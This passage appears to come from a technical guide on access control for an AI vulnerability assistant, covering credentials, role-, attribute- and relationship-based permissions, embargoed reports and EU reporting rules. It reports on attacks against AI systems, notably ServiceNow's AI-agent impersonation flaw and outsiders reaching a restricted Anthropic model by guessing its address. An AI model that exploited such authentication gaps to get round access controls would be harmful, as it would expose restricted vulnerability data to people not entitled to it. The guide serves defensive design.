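These measures protect only the entry points that use them. ServiceNow, whose software large companies use to manage their IT work, sells AI agents that act inside its platform. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a public record that ServiceNow wrote, describes a flaw that affected the company's Now Assist AI Agents and its Virtual Agent API, the interface through which other programs reach its chat assistant. The flaw could let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

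According to an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council, the fault lay partly in account linking, the step that matches a person on an outside service, such as a chat program, to an account inside the platform. The council said attackers could potentially have bypassed both two-step login and single sign-on, the central login that many companies use for all their software. If account linking accepts weak evidence of identity, an attacker can avoid the main login, even if it requires a passkey.

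Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found the flaw. CyberScoop reported that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, and that it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw before then. The public record followed on 12 January 2026. A flaw like this is close to the worst case for a vulnerability assistant. A stranger who could impersonate Ben through a chat window would have access to all 80 exposure records, because every permission check behind the login would work correctly and approve the request.

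### Credentials for programs

Programs have to authenticate too. The assistant's search program logs in to the database of 1,000 records, and the application logs in to the service that runs the language model. A program can't press a button on a security key, so it usually presents an API key, a long string that works like a password. One of these keys gives access to the assistant's own account, and so to all 100 restricted records.

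People are often careless with these keys. LiteLLM is a gateway program that passes requests from a company's applications to various AI models and stores the keys for them. Its example administrator key is "sk-1234". The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reported that the security company Wiz tried this key on 3,074 gateways reachable from the internet, and that 294 of them required a key but accepted this one.

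Keys also leak when developers leave them in exposed files. Researchers at Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, examined configuration files that websites expose by mistake, and they list temporary tokens that someone meant to replace but didn't among the contents. *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026), also from the company, describes the same problem with .env files, which hold a program's settings and often its passwords and keys.

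The usual remedy is rotation, replacing each key on a schedule and cancelling the old one. If a company rotates a key every T days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for T/2 days on average, or 45 days on a 90-day schedule. Rotating by hand much more often is tedious, and a missed step can stop the assistant from working, which is presumably why so many keys outlive their schedule.

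Short-lived certificates make replacement automatic. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular program until a particular time. The search program makes its own pair of keys, gets a certificate that lasts perhaps an hour, and proves to the database that it holds the matching private key. It never sends the private key anywhere, which gives a thief fewer chances to steal it. A thief who copied both the certificate and the private key could use them for half an hour on average instead of 45 days. The service that issues the certificates still needs a way to recognise the search program, and often the system that runs the company's servers confirms the program's identity. Short lifetimes don't help against an intruder who has taken over the server itself, because the intruder can keep requesting new certificates.

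### AI systems with no login at all

Many AI systems on the internet don't seem to require any credentials. In *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, Paganini (2026) reported in September that Mysterium VPN's researchers had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where a program can send requests to an AI system). Only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which rejects web requests that lack credentials.

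The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone. An application can let a request in and then check for a key or show a login form, and a count of HTTP gates could miss both. Some of the endpoints may also have been public on purpose. Mysterium VPN makes money when people worry about what they have exposed online, so it has an interest in a striking number.

Other surveys tested for access more directly. Many AI applications reach their tools and databases through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, in which authentication is optional. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight sent valid opening requests to MCP servers and recorded which ones accepted the connection without credentials. Many then returned a full list of their tools. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a similar probe, which listed tools and data but never ran anything. SC Media's *Internet-exposed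 Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that a joint study by SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000 exposed servers using Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. On 48% of them, the model could call tools.

These companies also sell security services, but their results support the same conclusion, as does a case with named victims. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reported that researchers had opened, without signing in, 35,578 applications built with the AI model Grok, and that some exposed internal data from X and 31 other organisations. These figures concern AI systems in general, and a security team would probably take more care than most. Still, a developer could easily make the same mistake by putting a trial version of a vulnerability assistant online for an afternoon with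 real exposure records in it.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations, but a group of outsiders gained access in April 2026. The incident is relevant to how a company knows who is using a restricted system, but not to the theft of vulnerability records, because the model isn't a store of vulnerability data.

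Most of the details come from Bloomberg's reporting, which other outlets summarised. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group in a private Discord chat began using the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They had guessed its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. An employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group made its guess using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg reported that the group used the model continually but not for cyberattacks.

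Anthropic confirmed much less. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems run by another company. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. By 28 April, Anthropic had reported that it had revoked the access and had no other access-control concerns, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. This implies that the access existed, but it doesn't confirm the guessed address or the contractor's part in it.

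If Bloomberg's sources are right, the system relied partly on the secrecy of its address where it should have relied on authentication. An address is a poor secret because it follows a pattern and people put it in emails and setup guides. A system that authenticates every request can publish its address without much risk.

If the group also needed the contractor's access, the guess alone can't have been enough. It is not public whether they used that person's own login, a credential that the contractor's staff shared, or a connection that Anthropic trusted because it came from the vendor. With a shared credential, Anthropic would see only that a request came from the vendor, and couldn't tell an approved employee from a friend on Discord. Individual logins would show whose account was in use, but wouldn't stop someone from lending that account to others. Temoshok and colleagues concede that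 almost no login technology can prevent deliberate sharing. The practical step for a company with a vulnerability assistant is to give each outside user a separate account and to insist that the contractor's systems authenticate people as strictly as its own do.

### A genuine login after the contract ends

Suppose the company gave Dana access to 12 exposure records for a repair job, and Dana's contract ended yesterday at 17:00. This morning Dana logs in with the right passkey, from the usual laptop, and asks which of the 12 machines still need work. The login system correctly identifies Dana. A stronger login would make that identification more certain, but it would not reveal that the contract had ended.

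Dana should no longer have access, but a passkey contains no information about that. Temoshok and colleagues require whoever runs the login system to cancel a user's credentials promptly once the user is no longer eligible, but someone has to report the change to them. The manager knows that the contract has ended, and the purchasing department may too. If the login system receives this information in a weekly update, Dana could have access for another seven days.

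Cancelling the passkey may not be enough either. If Dana last logged in at 16:00 yesterday, a 24-hour session lasts until 16:00 today. Many companies use a central login service that confirms users' identities to each application. Temoshok and colleagues point out that the service and the application run separate sessions, so ending one doesn't end the other. They also note that an access token, which lets a program act for a user, can stay valid long after the user has gone. An agent that Dana set up last month to check those 12 machines every night might therefore keep running.

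The company can avoid most of this by recording the end date when it grants access and having the assistant check that date at every question, not only at login. Dana's access then stops at 17:00 even if nobody remembers to remove it. Access will sometimes stop too early, for instance when a manager has agreed to an extension but the paperwork is late, and a repair may have to wait until someone corrects the date. That delay matters with 12 unpatched machines on the list, but one phone call can usually end it, whereas people are unlikely to call about access that should have stopped and didn't.

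## Role-based authorisation: permissions that follow the job

Dana's passkey still worked the morning after the contract ended, so the company needs a separate way to set what each person may do. A popular one is role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as "analyst" and then assigns people to those roles.

Roles save a lot of work. Ben is allowed to read 980 of the 1,000 records. If the company granted each permission separately, it would need 980 entries for him and would have to delete them all when he changed jobs. With a role, it needs one entry for Ben and one more for the next analyst it hires.

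### The formal model

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defined role-based access control (RBAC) in terms of sets and relations. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) developed those definitions into a specification. According to NIST, the model became an American national standard in February 2004.

The model starts with a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. Each permission pairs an action with an object, such as reading the exposure record for pay-03. Two relations connect the sets:

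UA ⊆ U × R (which users have which roles)

PA ⊆ P × R (which permissions belong to which roles)

A user can have several roles, and several roles can include the same permission. The model also has sessions. Each session s belongs to one user, who may activate only some of their roles in it:

roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}

The system allows a request for permission p in session s if and only if

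there is a role r in roles(s) with (p, r) ∈ PA.

When Ben asks to read the record for pay-03, the system finds the analyst role active in his session, finds the permission attached to that role, and allows the request. When he asks for the report on CVE-1900-0042, it finds no active role with the required permission, so it refuses. This lookup gives the same answer every time, unlike the models trained to respect roles in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025). The best of those models wrongly granted about 18% of unauthorised requests in one set of tests.

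Permissions in this model only ever grant access. A second role can therefore widen what Ben may do but never narrow it.

Sessions support least privilege because users can leave a powerful role inactive until they need it for a task. But in the basic model users can activate their own roles at any time. An intruder who has stolen a session token can do the same, and only has to know that the roles need activating.

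### Four roles for the vulnerability assistant

The company could start with these roles.

| Role | 900 public advisories | 80 exposure records | 20 embargoed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments developer (Ana) | Read, summarise, export | Read, summarise (payments team's machines only) | None |
| Analyst (Ben) | Read, summarise, export | Read, summarise, export | None |
| Responder (Chen) | Read, summarise, export | None | Read, summarise |
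| Administrator | Change permissions | Change permissions | Change permissions |

Ben can export exposure records because an analyst may need to load them into a repair-tracking system. Ana has no such need. She could still copy text from the screen, so withholding the export permission mainly prevents bulk copying.

The first three roles repeat the same permissions for public advisories, and a role hierarchy removes the repetition. The company defines a "reader" role with those permissions and places those three roles above it, so they inherit its permissions. Dana has only the reader role.

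Role hierarchies can also grant too much access. If the company put a "head of security" role above both analyst and responder, its holder would inherit access to all 100 restricted records, even though no maintainer had put that person on an embargo list. Sandhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with unfinished work that a project supervisor shouldn't see. They solve it with a private role, whose permissions no senior role inherits. The responder role should be private too.

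### Separation of duties

The administrator in the table can change who reads a record but can't read any of them through the assistant. That restriction is worth little if administrators can give themselves the analyst role. Separation of duties prevents this by making certain combinations of roles impossible. Ferraiolo and colleagues write a static rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and no user may have n or more of them. The company could adopt

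({administrator, analyst, responder}, 2),

and the system would then reject any attempt to give one person two of these roles. A dishonest administrator would need an accomplice. Sandhu and colleagues add that such rules fail if one person has two accounts, because the system counts accounts and not people.

A dynamic rule lets a person have conflicting roles but not activate them in the same session. Suppose the company replaces the static rule for analysts and responders with a dynamic one, so that Ben can have both roles. He can then read exposure records in one session and an embargoed report in another, but the assistant can't combine them into a list of servers open to an attack that has no fix.

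With a chat assistant, the company also has to clear the conversation when Ben switches roles, or text from the embargoed report may stay in the context window after the responder role is inactive. The rule can also block legitimate work, because a responder may need to work out which servers an embargoed flaw affects. A company might reasonably allow that combination for one or two people.

### Whether anyone should get a summary without the record

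Permission to summarise a record is in practice permission to read it with some loss of detail, so the company shouldn't grant it to anyone who isn't allowed to read the record. If Ana asked for a summary of an embargoed report that she may not read, a useful one would describe the flaw at least roughly, which was all Madhavapeddy needed to find an exploit. She could also ask follow-up questions until she had most of the report.

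Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents, summarises an encrypted file only for users who have the right both to view it and to extract, or copy, its contents. Someone who can only view the file gets a link to it instead. This restriction makes sense because a summary can end up in a new document outside the original's protection. Copilot reduces that risk in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook by giving new content the strictest sensitivity label among its sources.

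These limits have gaps. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot can return a document's contents to someone without the extract right if the document's encryption is separate from its label. A coding error also led Copilot to summarise confidential emails in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. The users could presumably read those emails already, so the fault was in the extra limit on summaries.

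Read permission seems enough for the vulnerability assistant to show a user a summary on their own screen. Saving the summary to a file or sending it to someone else should require export permission.

Separating the two permissions is most useful for a manager who needs to know how many payments servers have missed their repair deadline but not which ones. The company can give the manager permission to run one fixed count instead of a general permission to summarise. Sandhu and colleagues recommend permissions of this kind, such as "credit" and "debit" for a bank account in place of "read" and "write". Even a count can reveal which servers are overdue, particularly if the team has only one.

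### How Microsoft Security Copilot combines two sets of roles

Microsoft Security Copilot is an assistant for security teams that draws on data from Microsoft's other security products. According to Microsoft's *security copilot agents*, one of its agents identifies which of an organisation's devices a known vulnerability may affect and suggests fixes, so it handles data very similar to exposure records.

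The product has two roles of its own. A contributor can start sessions and run saved sets of prompts. An owner can also choose which plugins (connections to data sources) are available, manage capacity and see the usage dashboard. Microsoft states that neither role gives access to security data.

That access depends on the user's existing roles in the products that hold the data. An analyst with only the contributor role can open Security Copilot but can't get incidents from Microsoft Sentinel, a monitoring product. Adding the Sentinel Reader role gives the analyst access to them. Security Copilot retrieves the data on the user's behalf, within the user's permissions. The assistant in the running example uses its own account instead, so the company has to add a check of each user's permissions.

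Mistakes can occur in either of the two sets of roles. Microsoft originally gave everyone in a customer's organisation the contributor role by default. New customers now start with a narrower group of security roles, but older customers may still have the original setting. Several administrative roles elsewhere in Microsoft's products, including Billing Administrator, automatically include owner access. A billing administrator might therefore control the assistant's settings, but that role alone would not let them see security data.

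Shared sessions are a more serious exception. A user can send a colleague a link to a session, and the colleague needs only the contributor role to read every prompt and answer in it. Security Copilot doesn't check whether the colleague may see the underlying data. If Ben shared a session that listed every unpatched machine, Ana would see the whole list, even without permission to read the records it came from. Forwarding the link doesn't give anyone else access, and Ben could have pasted the list into an email anyway, but he might share a session for its last answer and forget what was in the first.

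### Temporary roles, reviews and leavers

A role that someone needs for only a few hours a week doesn't have to be active all week. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, a service for controlling powerful roles, distinguishes active assignments, which work immediately, from eligible ones, which the user must activate. Suppose Ben is eligible for the responder role. He requests it for four hours, gives a reason and completes a second login step. An approver gets an email and approves the request, and the role becomes active, then expires after four hours. The service keeps a history of these steps for auditors.

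If Ben does this twice a week, the role is active for 8 of the week's 168 hours, or about 5%. An intruder who steals Ben's session token at a random moment will probably find the role inactive and be unable to pass the login step or satisfy the approver. Malware that waits on Ben's laptop for the role to become active could still use it. The company also needs more than one approver, or a repair could stall while the only one is asleep.

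Temporary activation limits how long Ben has access, but while the role is active, Ben can do everything a permanent responder can.

People also keep roles they no longer need. When Ana moves from payments to another team, someone will add her new role quickly because she can't work without it, but nobody has the same reason to remove the old one. NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, calls for telling account managers when people leave, transfer or no longer need to know something, and for reviewing accounts periodically. Each organisation sets its own deadlines and decides how often to review.

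Access reviews work only if someone reads the list of who has access. Microsoft says in a promotional video that reviews are often late or "approved in bulk with little scrutiny". The video advertises an AI agent that recommends whose access to keep, so Microsoft had a reason to stress the problem, but a manager who has to confirm 200 names by Friday may well approve them all.

The company must also decide what happens to open sessions when someone leaves. Ferraiolo and colleagues allow a system either to end a user's sessions when it deletes the user or to wait for them to finish. Waiting would have left Dana's session open after the contract ended, so the system should end sessions at once for restricted records.

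### When one job needs many roles

Suppose the maintainers of the library affected by CVE-1900-0042 add Ben to their embargo list, and the company gives him the responder role. Ben works on one report, but the role lets him open all 20. Chen already has the same problem. The company has broken its agreement with the maintainers for the other 19 reports, even if nobody opens them.

The company could create a role for each report, but the roles wouldn't last. With 20 reports under embargo at any time and an average embargo of 45 days, it would create and delete about

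20 × 365 / 45 ≈ 162

roles a year. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, explain that RBAC assumes the permissions in a role change slowly while people come and go. With embargoed reports, the permissions change as fast as the people.

Exposure records cause a different difficulty. Suppose the company has 40 product teams, sorts its records into 3 levels of sensitivity, and wants to control reading and exporting separately. It may need as many as

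40 × 3 × 2 = 240

roles, such as "payments, high sensitivity, read". That is three roles for each of its 80 exposure records.

Roles only add permissions, so the company needs a role for each combination of team, sensitivity level and action. Separate roles for each team, level and action would total only 40 + 3 + 2 = 45, but combining them would give people too much access. If Ana needed only the highly sensitive payments records, giving her a "payments" role and a "high sensitivity" role would let her read every payments record and also every highly sensitive record belonging to the other 39 teams.

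Some combinations will never be needed, so 240 is the maximum number of roles. A third action would raise it to 360. With n yes-or-no conditions there can be 2ⁿ combinations, so ten conditions could require 1,024 roles. Kuhn and colleagues call this growth a "role explosion". A hierarchy can reduce the number of roles Ana has to hold, but the company still has to define every role.

### Whether roles are still easier to audit

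The usual alternative to roles is to decide each request by rules about attributes of the user and the record, or about relations between them. RAND lists OWASP's advice to prefer such rules to roles where appropriate. The main argument for roles is that an auditor can more easily find out what a person can do. A company needs to know this to work out, before any theft, what a thief could get with Ben's login. To see who can read the record for pay-03, the auditor looks up the roles with that permission and then the people who have those roles. Kuhn and colleagues warn that with attribute rules, the auditor may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the system uses.

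The argument is weaker for many real systems. Ferraiolo and colleagues require a system to list the people in a role, but make listing the role's permissions optional because many well-accepted products couldn't list them. An auditor using such a product can confirm that Ben is a responder but may not learn that responders can open 20 reports. A list of 240 roles is also hard to check, especially if several have similar names and nobody remembers why they exist.

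Kuhn and colleagues suggest using roles for conditions that rarely change and rules for the rest. If four of the ten conditions are stable and six are not, the company needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules, instead of 1,024 of either. In their role-centric version, rules can only remove permissions that a role has granted. The responder role would still cover all 20 embargoed reports, and a rule would limit Ben and Chen to the ones that name them. An auditor who looked only at the roles would overestimate how many reports Ben can open, but wouldn't miss any of them.

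## Fine-grained access control: permissions for each record, field and date

To limit Chen to the one embargoed report that names Chen, the company has to decide access to each report separately and change that decision on the day the report becomes public. Security engineers call rules this detailed fine-grained access control.

### Rules about attributes

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines attribute-based access control (ABAC) as granting or denying each request based on attributes of the user and the object, environment conditions, and policies that refer to them. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "team = payments". Environment conditions are circumstances that don't depend on the user or the object, such as the time of day or the current threat level.

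A role can be one of the user's attributes, so Hu and colleagues treat RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC. The practical difference is that an ABAC rule can require several things at once, so one rule can do the work of the 240 roles for teams, sensitivity levels and actions:

```
allow if record.team = user.team
     and record.sensitivity is in user.levels
     and action is in user.actions
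```

With the values "payments", "high" and "read", Ana could read the highly sensitive payments records and no others. A new developer gets the right access as soon as someone enters three values, and nobody has to edit the rule.

The drawback is that access now depends on those values being correct. If someone tags the record for pay-03 with the wrong team, that whole team can immediately read it, even though no administrator decided to allow this. Hu and colleagues mention that a system can also store how fresh and reliable each attribute is. A rule could then ignore, for example, a week-old report on a laptop's state.

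### A rule for embargoed reports

The company wants Chen to be able to read an embargoed report that names Chen, as long as the embargo is in force and Chen is using a managed device, meaning one whose software and settings the company controls. After publication, everyone may read it. A first attempt at the rule might look like this:

```
may_read(user, report):
    if report.published:
        allow
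    if user is in report.named_people
       and now < report.embargo_end
       and user.device is managed:
        allow
    otherwise:
        deny
```

Suppose the embargo on CVE-1900-0042 ends on 1 March, but the maintainers are running late and publish on 3 March.

| Request to read the report | 20 February | 2 March | 4 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, managed laptop | Deny | Deny | Allow |
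| Ben, managed laptop | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| Chen, managed laptop | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| Chen, own phone | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| Dana, own laptop | Deny | Deny | Allow |

The results for 20 February and 4 March are what the company wanted. But on 2 March nobody can read the report, because the embargo has expired and the advisory isn't out yet. Chen loses access just when the company should be preparing for publication. The rule accurately translates the English sentence, which didn't allow for a late advisory. The simplest fix is to delete the end-date line, so that Chen keeps access until publication, and to have the system remind someone when the date passes.

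The report stays restricted until someone confirms that the advisory is public. Maintainers sometimes extend an embargo, and if the report opened automatically on the original date and nobody had told the company about the extension, the assistant would release it early. If the person responsible forgets to confirm, the assistant withholds information that anyone can find on the web, which is less harmful than an early release.

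This one rule makes a separate role for each report unnecessary, though someone still has to enter the right names.

### Rules about relations

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) grants or denies requests based on stored relationships, such as "is a maintainer of". *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known design, which checks permissions for Google Drive, Calendar, YouTube and many other Google services. OpenFGA is an open-source program that follows the same design.

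Zanzibar stores each relation as object#relation@user. In slightly simplified notation, the company could store:

```
team:payments#member@ana
server:pay-03#maintainer@team:payments#member
record:17#server@server:pay-03
report:CVE-1900-0042#named@chen
```

The second line makes every member of the payments team a maintainer of pay-03. Record 17 is the exposure record for that server. The company adds a general rule that a server's maintainers may read its exposure records. When Ana asks for record 17, the system follows the links from the record to the server, then to the team, then to Ana, and allows the request. If she changes teams, someone deletes the first line and she loses access to all the payments team's records.

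For the same request, an RBAC system would check whether any of Ana's roles grants the permission, and an ABAC system would compare her team with the team on the record. ReBAC works well when permission depends on a chain of links like this one. It fits the embargo rule less well, because the stored relation can't include a date or the state of a laptop. A company would probably use relations for the lists of names and attributes for the remaining conditions.

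Zanzibar can also list everyone who has access to an object, including through a group, which is useful for embargoes. If the maintainers agreed to name the company's incident team instead of Chen, and a manager added Ben to the team a month later, Ben would gain access without the maintainers hearing about it. A weekly list of everyone with access would show the change.

A large system keeps copies of its permissions on many servers, and some copies are slightly out of date. Suppose the maintainers drop someone from the embargo list at 10:00 and add steps for reproducing the flaw at 10:05. A server still using the permissions from 09:59 would show the new steps to the person who had just lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Their solution is to store a timestamp with each version of the content and to check it only against permissions at least as recent:

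T(permissions) ≥ T(content).

The person might still be able to open the older version for a while, but could have read that before 10:00 anyway.

### Permissions for single fields

A report contains several pieces of information, and they don't all help an attacker equally.

| Field | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Existence of the report | Almost nothing, unless it is clear what the report concerns |
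| Severity | Whether the flaw is worth looking for |
| Product | Where to look |
| Type of flaw | What to look for |
| Description | Usually the faulty part of the program and the reason it fails |
| Steps to reproduce it | A starting point for a working exploit |

A rumour of a flaw may be enough to find an exploit, so the product and the type of flaw are nearly as sensitive as the description. Titles can be just as revealing. Anthropic has released details of a finding in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts network connections, with the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sha.c:733", which gives the kind of error, the file and the line number.

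A report's severity is safer to show when the report could concern many products. Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 open-source projects, so learning that one of them has another high-severity flaw would be of little use to an attacker. But suppose the payments servers use 12 outside libraries and the assistant tells Ana that there is one high-severity report about them. An intruder with Ana's login would then know to look for a serious flaw in those 12 libraries.

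For the same reason, the company should control who can learn that a report exists. Hu and colleagues list discovering an object and reading it as separate operations. Ana should get neither permission for the report on CVE-1900-0042. A security manager could safely see that the company holds 20 embargoed reports, five of them critical, as long as the count can't be broken down by product.

An advisory may describe a flaw without explaining how to trigger it, so "everyone may read it after publication" should apply only to the fields the advisory contains. Until the finder releases the reproduction steps, the company might let only Chen and Ben, who needs them to test the fix, read them.

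With exposure records, the field to hide is usually the machine's name.

### Anthropic's ledger: release by stages

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found, with 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. The company reveals the fields in stages, in an order that mostly fits the argument above. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the stages.

| Stage | What the public can see |
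|---|---|
| Before the maintainer knows | A hash and the date of the commitment |
| After the report to the maintainer | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, usually with a page of details |

The hash is a commitment to the finding's details. Anthropic puts those details into a document, m, and publishes only the fingerprint c = H(m), where H is the hash function SHA-3-512. The document includes the project, title, description, reproduction steps, severity ratings so far and a hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic writes it in a fixed format, with fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, because even one extra space would change the hash.

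The hash binds Anthropic to the text. To publish a different document m′ later, perhaps one with a more flattering severity rating, it would need H(m′) = H(m). Even if it prepared both documents in advance, the standard search for a matching pair would take about

2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷

attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

Hiding the content is harder, because anyone who can guess the document can hash the guess and compare. Suppose the document contained only the project, one of 20 types of flaw and one of four severity levels. There would be

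680 × 20 × 4 = 54,400

possibilities, and a laptop could try them all in under a second. Anthropic's real documents are much safer because a guess has to match the full description character for character. Someone who had found the same flaw independently still couldn't confirm it from the ledger, since they would have described it in different words. But Anthropic enters "null" for anything it doesn't yet know, so an early entry with few details could be easier to guess.

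The usual protection is a salt, a long random string r that the author hashes along with the document, so that c = H(r ‖ m). If r has 256 random bits, the hash hides even a one-word document until the author publishes r. Anthropic doesn't list a salt among its fields. Its descriptions are probably long enough not to need one, but a company that copied the scheme for short exposure records would need a salt.

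A reader can check a commitment as follows:

1. Save the hash from the ledger while the finding is still secret.
2. When the disclosure window closes, download the original document from the finding's page.
3. Compute its SHA-3-512 hash.
4. Compare the result with the saved hash.

A match proves that the author had written this exact text by the time the reader saved the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw was real or that the date in the ledger is right. That date comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. An author could also commit to several versions and reveal the one that turned out best. Anthropic makes this harder to conceal by never removing a hash, so withdrawn entries stay visible.

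A hash also can't ensure that an entry is revealed on time. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity counted ten findings that were still hidden after the 90-day deadline, about three weeks after the launch. The ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE Anthropic had mentioned when it announced the project, but now includes it.

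The hashes are of little use in a vulnerability assistant, because Ana isn't asking the company to prove what it knew in February. The order of release is more useful to copy, although severity reveals much more across 12 libraries than across 680 projects.

### Labels for people who pass reports on

Access rules work inside one company's systems, but reports travel between organisations by email and phone. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) gives senders a simple way to limit how widely recipients share them. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published the current version in *TRAFFIC LIGHT PROTOCOL (TLP)* (2022).

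TLP:RED information is for the individual recipients only. *Traffic Light Protocol*, a guide from the Italian energy company Enel, forbids them to share it outside the exchange or meeting where they received it. TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share information with colleagues who need to know, and TLP:AMBER extends this to the organisation's clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit on sharing.

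The report's label could determine whether Chen may tell Ana about CVE-1900-0042. Chen can't tell her if the maintainers marked the report RED, but can if they marked it AMBER+STRICT, because Ana runs the servers and needs to know. Chen might reasonably ask the maintainers to change the label, though they might reasonably refuse if thousands of companies use the library.

To enforce a label, the company has to store it as an attribute and write a rule that uses it. AMBER+STRICT excludes people outside the company, but "need to know" can't be checked with a simple comparison, so a person still has to decide which colleagues qualify. The company also has to decide whether Dana, a contractor, counts as a colleague. Asking the maintainers would be safer than relying on a default setting.

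### The EU's reporting platform

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements on the EU market to report certain flaws to the authorities, sometimes before a fix exists. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, this duty applies to flaws for which there is reliable evidence of an attack, and to severe security incidents. From 11 December 2027, the duty will also cover organisations that support open-source projects.

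Most embargoed reports therefore fall outside the duty, including the one on CVE-1900-0042 as long as nobody has exploited the flaw. Once a manufacturer learns of an attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

Under the Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the manufacturer sends these reports through a single platform to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where it has its main establishment. ENISA gets access at the same time. The national team must then pass the notification on without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available. If the product is sold throughout the EU, the notification reaches 28 organisations (27 national teams and ENISA), possibly before the flaw is fixed. National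 teams also give the authorities that enforce product rules the information they need to do so, and the manufacturer must inform affected users.

A national team may delay sharing in exceptional circumstances. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. The risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, and handling restrictions such as TLP labels must be insufficient to control them. In addition, at least one of these must be true:

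- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other protection within 72 hours. If it doesn't arrive, the team must share the notification.
- The notification contains enough to create an exploit. The team shares it once there is a fix or useful guidance.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect themselves, and send the rest when a fix or other protection is available.
- The team is an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure. It can wait until the parties consent, but no longer than strictly necessary.

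A team can also withhold a notification from a counterpart whose security is in doubt, or stop sending notifications through the platform after a security incident there. These rules amount to an ABAC policy in legal language, with conditions on the record, the recipient and the circumstances. The European Commission also accepts part of the rumour argument, noting that some notifications could let people with limited skills build an exploit without further research, for instance when a vulnerable version differs only slightly from a safe one.

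Keeping details from ENISA is harder. The manufacturer has to state in its 72-hour notification that attackers have exploited the flaw in only one member state, that sharing the details would harm that state's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent high risk. The Act keeps this exception separate from the rules on delays between national teams, although ENISA's guidance partly merges the two. When the exception applies, ENISA initially learns only that a notification exists, that someone raised security grounds, and, in general terms, which product is affected and the nature of the exploit.

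These are almost the opposite of the fields in Anthropic's ledger, where Anthropic discloses the project and type of flaw last. The difference makes sense because ENISA is a single agency with a legal duty to protect the information, whereas anyone can read the ledger. A company should likewise decide which fields each group of readers can see, since a product name that is safe to show Chen may not be safe to show the whole payments team.

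The Act makes ENISA responsible for securing the platform and for telling the national teams and the Commission about any security incident on it. It also calls for specifications under which recipients share details of unfixed flaws only with those who need to know. ENISA says that users log in to personal accounts with multi-factor authentication, and that national teams and selected manufacturers took part in tests before the launch.

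Permissions within one manufacturer are fairly coarse. A manufacturer can have one primary and 20 secondary representatives, and all 21 can open every notification it has submitted, but not each other's drafts. A representative can submit up to 20 notifications before the national team has confirmed their link to the manufacturer. With a 24-hour deadline, accepting a few false reports is probably better than delaying a real one. Secondary representatives can join only if a primary representative whom the team has already verified invites them, which limits the risk of a stranger reading existing notifications this way.

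### Whether detailed rules fail too often

Detailed rules give people more chances to make mistakes. Even the short embargo rule above was wrong on 2 March, and a real system would have dozens of rules and thousands of attributes. Software makers make these mistakes too. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in Gitea, a program for hosting source code. Judging by its title, the flaw let a key meant for one repository expose data from others.

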